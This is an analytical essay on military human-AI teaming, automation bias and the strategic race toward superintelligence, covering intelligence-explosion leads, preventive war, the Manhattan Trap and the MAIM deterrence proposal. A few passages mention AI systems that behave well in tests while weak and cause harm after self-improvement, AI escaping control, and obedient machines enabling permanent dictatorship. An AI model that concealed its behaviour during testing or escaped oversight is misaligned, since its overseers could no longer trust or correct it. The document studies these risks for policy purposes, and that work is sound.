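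As machines improve, it becomes harder for a human operator to make them more accurate. Suppose a program misidentifies 10 aircraft in every 100, and an operator who can overrule it catches half of those errors. She corrects five answers, so the team is more accurate than the program alone as long as she wrongly overrules fewer than five of the 90 the program got right. If the program misidentifies only one aircraft in 100 and she still catches half its errors, she corrects one answer in every 200 aircraft, and she cancels that gain if she wrongly overrules just one of the 198 correct answers.

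A newer study found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and code experiments with generative AI, which produces text and images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner did better alone. That shortfall is larger than the one in the 2024 study, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the results included a test of the AI on its own. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

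In the update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, the AI gave advice and a person then decided the same question, much as an officer in the loop approves a machine's targets. This arrangement, which armies promise most often, has a poor record.

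Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that a typical experiment gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.17 without feedback and beat it by 0.12 with feedback, but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment deliberately varied the feedback. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice, with teams beating the better partner by 0.30 with feedback and falling short by 0.31 without it.

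Training can help, because an army can run thousands of practice cases and tell its operators the answers. In war, operators learn the answers late or never, since an officer who rejects a target seldom finds out what it was. They would have to learn in peacetime when to trust the machine, and what they learned might not apply if the enemy changed the conditions too much.

### Forecasting as a test of judgment

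Supporters of human-machine teams can reply that war isn't much like spotting fake hotel reviews, and that people contribute judgment when the facts are unclear. Forecasting contests test a similar kind of judgment, because entrants must put probabilities on real events before anyone knows the outcome.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a more controlled way. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points.

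Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a government that could not tell good forecasting programs from bad ones would get much worse advice. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test, said in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up there as well. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction.) Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this test compares each new AI with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots competed in the same season.

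Commanders often need to know how moving a brigade to the border would change the chance of an attack, and seldom ask only whether the enemy will attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such "if" questions in a test about a year earlier. Specialists still think it is weaker than the top human forecasters on these questions, though they expect it to improve gradually. People still have a real advantage here, and it matters to generals, but it may not last, given that the 20-point gap closed within a year.

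These contests don't directly test human-machine teams, but they may do so indirectly. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals in Wilson's comparison did so, they were working partly as human-machine teams, and they only tied with the machines.

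### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

A person can improve a machine's decisions only by disagreeing with it at the right moments. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, can prevent this. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no warning and acting on a false warning.

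Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used such advice. Each participant saw pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and had to use details such as the shape of the wings and tail to say whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the experimenters had made right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

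People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew a little and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. The results fit this conclusion, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes for the better. Participants had also scored only about 53% in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

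In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% for the survey group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better practice scores.

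They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure probably overstates their distrust of machines. The 516 cases they count for the cadets are roughly all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people who had been right from the start and had nothing to change. The finding about wrong advice is more solid, and it suggests that training may help. However, the cadets were not under fire, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

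During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft that their systems had mistaken for missiles. One system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the crew followed the computer's recommendation and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. The other battery's system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, of which nine destroyed missiles and two destroyed these aircraft.

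The crews were not solely to blame. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of failures in which the machine made an error and the Army's usual practice was to rely on the automatic settings. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the armed forces buy and develop software. If he is right, training operators better would solve only part of the problem, because much of it starts years before a crew uses the system.

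Teaching crews to distrust the machine is no solution. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy defers more to human judgment in running its Aegis air-defence system than the Army did with Patriot. Yet in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say in the cadet study that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Patriot crew had made the opposite mistake, trusting a system that was wrong. Training that makes one of these mistakes less likely could easily make the other more likely.

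### Is the team only a stage?

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, an early advocate of human-machine partnership, expected it to end. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he conceded that machines might eventually do the thinking alone. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little thinking "of military significance" on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about fifteen years for the partnership, but said it could be ten or five hundred.

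The evidence since then mostly supports his view that the partnership is temporary, at least in tasks that depend on skill. People improved chess computers' play for a while, then no longer did. In the experiments, people help when they are the stronger partner and do harm when they are the weaker one. In forecasting, they lost most of their lead over machines in a year. People stop helping once they can no longer tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, which can happen before the machine is perfect. This will take longer in some military tasks than in others, and the speed of combat may lead armies to remove people before it happens.

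Others reply that the person's role is to take responsibility, however skilled the machine is. A court martial can punish an officer but not a program. Soldiers and citizens may accept an order to kill, or to risk death, partly because the law or the voters can remove the person who gave it. Some decisions in war also depend on values as well as predictions. A machine might estimate better than any general that 5,000 people would die in taking a town, but whether the town is worth those deaths depends on what a country values, and greater accuracy does not give a machine the right to decide that.

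People care who sends them to war, but a forecasting company's customers want accurate forecasts and have little reason to care who makes them. The co-founder of one such company, FutureSearch, says that its own superforecaster, Tom Liptay, knows "he's not secure in his job", according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

This reply seems right about governments and senior commanders, but much weaker for the operator at a console. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias erodes people's ability to use military AI responsibly. If the officer with the photographs has to approve 60 targets an hour, and is almost always wrong when she objects, her signature makes her the person an inquiry can blame but gives her no real control.

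Responsibility makes more sense where people still have a real choice, such as over what counts as a target or how many mistakes are acceptable. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human judgment before any operator saw a name. An army could preserve that kind of responsibility with a few accountable people at the top and nobody checking individual targets. Most people imagine much more human control than that when a government promises to keep humans in charge.

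## The view that the first power to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate

Some people expect research, more than combat, to decide the next great contest between states. They think the first country to get AI to improve AI will soon have better weapons of every kind, perhaps so much better that even a nuclear power could not resist it. If they are right, which country starts an intelligence explosion first matters far more than how a crew shares decisions with its machines. American officials now talk about AI in similar terms, although it is not clear that they expect an intelligence explosion.

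### How months become years

Shulman (2009) compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, partly because believers in the singularity kept saying that competition would defeat any attempt at regulation. Soon afterwards, Shulman and Armstrong, who both researched the dangers of AI, worked out what the rivals would be competing for.

People who held this view worried about a sudden acceleration of all weapons research. A government might run a secret project to get a few months of sole access to advanced AI, then use it to start an intelligence explosion and develop new sensors, missiles and defences far faster than anyone else. They were not very worried about armed robots, because a country that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

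Suppose two countries have equally good weapons and do research at the same pace. One reaches an intelligence explosion six months before the other, and its research then runs at twenty times the old pace. In those six months it makes ten years' worth of progress, while the other country makes six months' worth and ends up nine and a half years behind.

If the second country then has an equally fast explosion, the gap stops growing but does not close. The second country gets each new weapon a little under six months after its rival, a delay equal to nearly a decade of research at the old pace. The size of the lead depends heavily on how much research accelerates. If research only doubles in speed, the first country ends the six months just half a year ahead by the same measure, and few generals would consider that enough to start a war.

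Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many weapons generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival. They also looked at how long past leads had lasted. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If technology advanced twenty times as fast as it did then, a four-year lead like the American one over the Soviet Union would allow about as much progress as separates the biplanes of 1918 from the stealth bombers of the 1990s. But Soviet spies helped shorten that lead, and a spy can copy a computer program much more easily than a bomb factory.

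They made two further points that make the race look worse. One is that developing the technology could itself cause a catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. Many scholars think the danger from advanced AI is far greater. A system might behave well in tests, while it is weak, and do great harm once it has improved itself.

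A race increases this danger because haste conflicts with safety. More computing power lets a country run its AI faster or in more copies, but people can then no longer follow in detail what the AI is doing. An accident would threaten everyone, while the winner would keep most of the benefits, so each government has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world. Shulman and Armstrong expected the lead to go to the governments that were most careless or most optimistic about the risk.

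Shulman and Armstrong also argued that an AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, distinctive plants, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor throughout a country. Cheating would also be harder to punish. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect sanctions, but a state that completed an intelligence explosion in secret might be strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong nevertheless thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since a treaty could protect them from both defeat and disaster.

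### What makes an advantage decisive

The prize in this race is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete domination of the world.

Ordinary military superiority falls well short of a decisive advantage. The United States is far stronger than North Korea and would win almost any battle between them, but it cannot simply impose its will, because North Korea might reply with nuclear weapons. For a decisive advantage, the United States would need to be able to destroy or block those weapons so reliably that the threat no longer restrained it, and to do the same to the much larger arsenals of Russia and China.

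Sole possession of the most powerful weapon may not be enough for a country to dominate. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had few of them, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe. Shulman and Armstrong point out that keeping the monopoly by force would have been very expensive and killed many people. They thought a power with a large lead from an intelligence explosion could keep a monopoly by force with much less money and far fewer deaths.

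Bostrom argued that whether the leading project would have rivals depends largely on how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes days, a second project is unlikely to be at the same stage, so the leader will probably be alone. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, spy and catch up. If it takes months or years, either could happen. He also distinguished having a decisive advantage from using it. A government might hold back because of scruples, internal disagreement or fear that it had miscalculated, much as the United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union in 1946.

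### Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first and by a comfortable margin. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but he estimates that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very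 fast.

His numbers only partly support this. If a decade brought a century of progress, ten times the normal pace, a country three years ahead would gain 27 years on its rival, a gap like the one in the Gulf War. A country one year ahead would gain only nine. To turn a one-year lead into a 20-year gap, research would have to run at more than twenty times the normal pace. He expects progress to be somewhat faster than a century per decade, so the claim may hold for longer leads, but for short ones the explosion would have to be much faster.

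Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Other analysts dispute that nuclear forces would be so easy to defeat.

Aschenbrenner did not think an American lead was secure. In 2024 he rated the best Chinese models as comparable to those of second-tier American companies, but he saw a clear path for China to catch up. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole United States possessed, so it could probably build larger data centres. It could also steal the important ideas, or even a finished AI system able to do AI research, from American laboratories with poor security. It could then start its own intelligence explosion at once,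 and could overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions. He therefore considered securing the laboratories part of keeping the lead.

Aschenbrenner's most important argument for safety is that a lead gives a country time to pause. He expected AI companies to have difficulty controlling systems smarter than people, and thought they might need to stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to solve the problem. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, as he puts it, and still be a year and a half ahead after the pause. A country only two months ahead would probably not stop, because it would end up four months behind.

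Using a lead to make AI safe is a reasonable answer to Shulman and Armstrong's fear of haste, but a pause sacrifices more than it seems to. If progress is twenty times faster than before, pausing for six months gives up what would once have been ten years of progress. A government cannot spend the same six months both making its AI safe and getting further ahead in weapons, and its generals will recognize that trade-off. It also has to know how far ahead it is. Since its rivals will keep their best work secret, it may well underestimate its lead and be afraid to use any of it for safety.

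Aschenbrenner thought a treaty between the great powers was fanciful, at least early on. Governments that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also realise that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each would expect the other to cheat. He wanted the democracies to win first and then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear weapons. That precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the United States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, its chief rival, and five countries already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

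His own forecasts also suggest that verification would be easier than Shulman and Armstrong feared. He expected the largest AI data centres to need 100 gigawatts of power, and a site that size would be very hard to hide, even if inspectors could not tell what its computers were doing. Verification may become harder later. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

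Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner never explains how the last step would work. He seems to assume that China would watch the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses.

### From a Manhattan Project to a Super Intelligence Force

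These ideas had reached Washington before Aschenbrenner wrote. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, policy circles took up the beliefs that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. It connects several people with this thinking, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found Biden's senior officials unusually blunt in private about judging every move by whether it would stop China from getting ahead.

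In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. This was the clearest official statement of the view so far. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman (2025) noted in *The Manhattan Trap* that the proposal had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

The Trump administration took up the language of a race without adopting the plan. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In November 2025 Trump's Genesis Mission order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for research with AI, and compared the effort to the Manhattan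 Project. The order aims to speed up science, not to build AGI, but Shulman and Armstrong thought that faster research in every field was what would give a country its military lead.

On 29 September 2026, hours after a lunch with technology executives, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, so it could cover software as basic as a spam filter. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose another definition. The newspaper says the change is an attempt to improve the technology's public image, when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter limits on it.

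Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* also lists Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group's report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

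"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He argued that coming second would increase the risks, especially from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. Trump had similarly suggested in September that winning would help to address the dangers of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

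This sounds like Aschenbrenner, but it leaves out an essential step in his argument, which is that a lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment. Clayton has rejected a pause, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, and compares AI with aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and its safety together. A lead does not by itself improve safety if the government never intends to use it to slow down. Clayton may also not be thinking of an intelligence explosion, since "super intelligence" now means any AI in official American usage. A country can want to be first in AI to help its exports, spying and ordinary weapons.

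American policy on chips is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, point out that Trump has reversed limits on selling advanced chips to China, although China needs such chips to compete. A government that held this belief would presumably not sell them to its main rival.

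Washington has done more to stop theft, one of Aschenbrenner's main worries. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of leading American models by "distilling" them, that is, training new models on their answers. In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes one of the task force's aims as protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states.

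### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a worldwide slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, the foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

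In June another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that AI should not belong to the major countries or become a field of rivalry, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument in China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). She accepts that powerful AI could escape human control or make military crises less stable, and wants the two countries to discuss safety standards and crisis communication. She also writes that China is no longer merely catching up.

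A country with no interest in domination would say this, but so would one that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down, so the statements are weak evidence by themselves. Xi Jinping has sounded more competitive when speaking to the Party. At a Politburo session in April 2025, he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, while warning of "unprecedented risks". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which reports the speech, cautions that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages because Beijing debates policy in secret.

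Part of the dispute is about translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which English-language reports usually translate as AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, says the phrase can also mean something more ordinary, such as AI with many uses. The sceptic adds that a much-publicised Chinese "megaproject" in AI had a budget of only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects.

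Spending and policy seem to support the sceptic's view. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing's strategy puts long-term economic development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence. The scholar Di Dongsheng expects China to compete fiercely with the United States for customers. In *China's AI Strategy*, he sees other countries as the decisive battleground and wants China to win them over with open-source models and low prices. A state that followed his advice would be giving away its best technology, which would make little sense if it expected a few months' sole possession to settle the contest.

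China could still change course. Aschenbrenner wrote that it had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he expected an enormous effort once it did. Evidence that China was not racing in 2025 therefore doesn't refute him, although it means the United States had more time than he feared.

### Whose monopoly?

Shulman and Armstrong warned that a country with a monopoly on an intelligence explosion might make its position permanent, and that the result could be endless totalitarian rule. Their warning would apply to the United States if it won. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictatorship might become permanent. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A robot army would always obey, and machines could watch each citizen for signs of disloyalty, so a coup or revolt would be unlikely to succeed.

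Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator too. A president who wanted to cancel an election today would need the cooperation of thousands of officers, officials and police, and many of them would refuse. With an obedient robot force, he would need far fewer people. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, writing that anyone with such power would find it terribly tempting to use.

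He argues in his defence that a Chinese monopoly would be worse. He points to the Communist Party's mass surveillance, its detention of about a million Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong. He admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but he thinks losing the race would put everything at risk. American leaders, by contrast, face elections, courts and a free press. He does not claim to know which values are right, but prefers democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes.

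If one of the two governments is bound to get a monopoly, this is a strong argument, and most people in democracies would probably accept it. But if China is not seeking a monopoly, or if neither country can get far enough ahead to have one, the alternative to American domination is a world with several powers, much like the present one. Katzke and Futerman describe another alternative, a system of joint control that includes China, which is similar to Good's proposal to put the machine under the United Nations but more modest. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which would have no say in American or Chinese decisions, have good reason to prefer either alternative to a monopoly.

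The defence also relies on institutions that superintelligence could weaken. Courts and elections restrain a president because other people carry out the courts' rulings and accept the voters' decision. If machines that obey only the president replace most of those people, the restraint largely disappears, and an American monopoly becomes less different from a Chinese one. People who want the United States to win therefore need to settle who could give such a system orders and who could countermand them. Congress would have to write those rules before the system existed, because afterwards it might be unable to enforce them.

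## The view that the race itself would cause war

A government that expects its rival to gain such a monopoly can attack the rival's laboratories and data centres first, while it is still strong enough. On this view, the most dangerous time comes before anyone has superintelligence, when one government thinks another is about to get it. That government may start a war even if it is mistaken.

### Why the side that is falling behind might strike first

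The bargaining model of war explains war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Such a deal nearly always exists, because both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two equally strong countries quarrel over something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10). If they split the prize equally without fighting, each gets 50.

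Now suppose both countries know that by next year one of them will be almost certain to win a war. The other would then have to accept whatever its rival offered, perhaps nothing, whereas a war today is worth 40 to it. The rising country would promise an equal split for ever, since it also prefers 50 to 40, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was strong. So the declining country attacks, even though both would have been better off with the equal split. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell for the classic account of how a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts.

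*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how well AI fits this pattern. In it, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND points out that a preventive attack could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or the people who build AI, using anything from missiles to covert sabotage, without resembling an invasion. The leading country might also attack to protect its lead.

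Mueller argues that a motive for war is not enough, because a government must also decide that force would help, and China's government might not. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then destroy what it hoped to copy. It might also doubt that the US government could take control of a system that a private company had built.

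Past preventive attacks are only a partial guide. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to keep those countries from getting nuclear weapons, but neither could retaliate with such weapons, as the United States and China can. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation, and so sees less reason for extreme measures. If he is right and governments know it, most of the motive for preventive war disappears. But a frightened government might not know it, so Mueller gives more weight to what leaders believe about AI than to how fast it is advancing.

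### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. The case needs two assumptions. One is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden leap in power and a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. Both are needed because the case depends on there being a decisive advantage to gain and rivals competing for it. Katzke and Futerman claim only that anyone who wants to race for this reason must accept both assumptions, not that either is true.

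A rival that fits these assumptions would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on the project would risk nuclear war, but doing nothing would mean certain defeat. The rival would have to attack before the project succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. If China doesn't realise what superintelligence means, it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. If the United States tried to hide the project, its electricity use, building sites, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. If China thought it had a good chance of winning, the race would be so close that neither side could risk the pause for safety that Aschenbrenner promised.

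Spying makes the problem worse. The United States gains little from its effort if Chinese spies can steal the work, but stopping them would leave force as China's only option. Moving the project to one heavily guarded site would make theft harder but also give an attacker a single target.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a study of war games in which players who were losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. The players risked nothing, so their choices are weak evidence of what a government would do.

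A country that built an AI able to defeat the great powers would face two further dangers even if it avoided war. The AI would threaten the country itself if it escaped control. A decisive lead would require the AI to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, and the country's own safety researchers would probably be unable to keep up either. If the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow the democracy they had set out to defend.

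Many supporters of a race accept that it is dangerous but think it inevitable. They treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* treats it as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. In its illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, but the argument requires them this way round.)

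With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even fairly poor verification could support a treaty. But they also say that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state, and a score of 0 hardly reflects that. If that outcome scored −100 and the other numbers stayed the same, a government would have to be about 93% sure its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and verification would have to be very good.

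The argument also fails for a government that would rather win alone than share restraint, because for that government the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner seems to prefer that the United States win alone. So the dispute is largely about how good winning would be, which depends on whether the winner could control its machine and its own leaders.

### What a race does to caution

A race can also end in disaster without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, there is a 40% chance that its AI works and a 60%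 chance of disaster for everyone.

Three numbers determine how much risk the teams take. The first is the number of teams, *n*. The second is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The third, *μ*, measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

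Suppose there are five teams with full enmity, *μ* is 2, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each team settles on a safety level of 0.4. If one team cut this by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point. A win is worth 0.4 to it, the chance that its AI works, so it would gain 0.2 points. But it would also add 1% to the risk of disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, and so lose the same 0.2 points. The gain and loss cancel, so no team has a reason to change. In general, the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

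The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here. There is an exception when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Surprisingly, knowing more also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak has to neglect safety to have any chance of winning. When every team's ability is known to all, the leader bases its safety level on how far ahead it is. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 picks a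 safety level of only 0.3.

This complicates the hope that openness will calm a race. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI is dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Brundage on accidents but doesn't settle the matter, because the teams in it can't attack one another or make agreements. Knowledge about rivals that tempts a leading team to hurry in an open race could reassure it under a treaty by showing that nobody is close to breaking the limit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared technology to reduce enmity, and warn that secrecy could hinder trust.

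### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think rivals are bound to threaten each other's AI projects, and want to use that threat to create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed this in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

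The threat is that other countries will sabotage any country's bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. They would do so because the project's owner might dominate them if it worked, and everyone might suffer if the owner lost control. A government that knows its rivals will act has much less reason to try.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. A worried government would start with spying and covert interference that spoils a rival's training of new models. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down before any physical attack.

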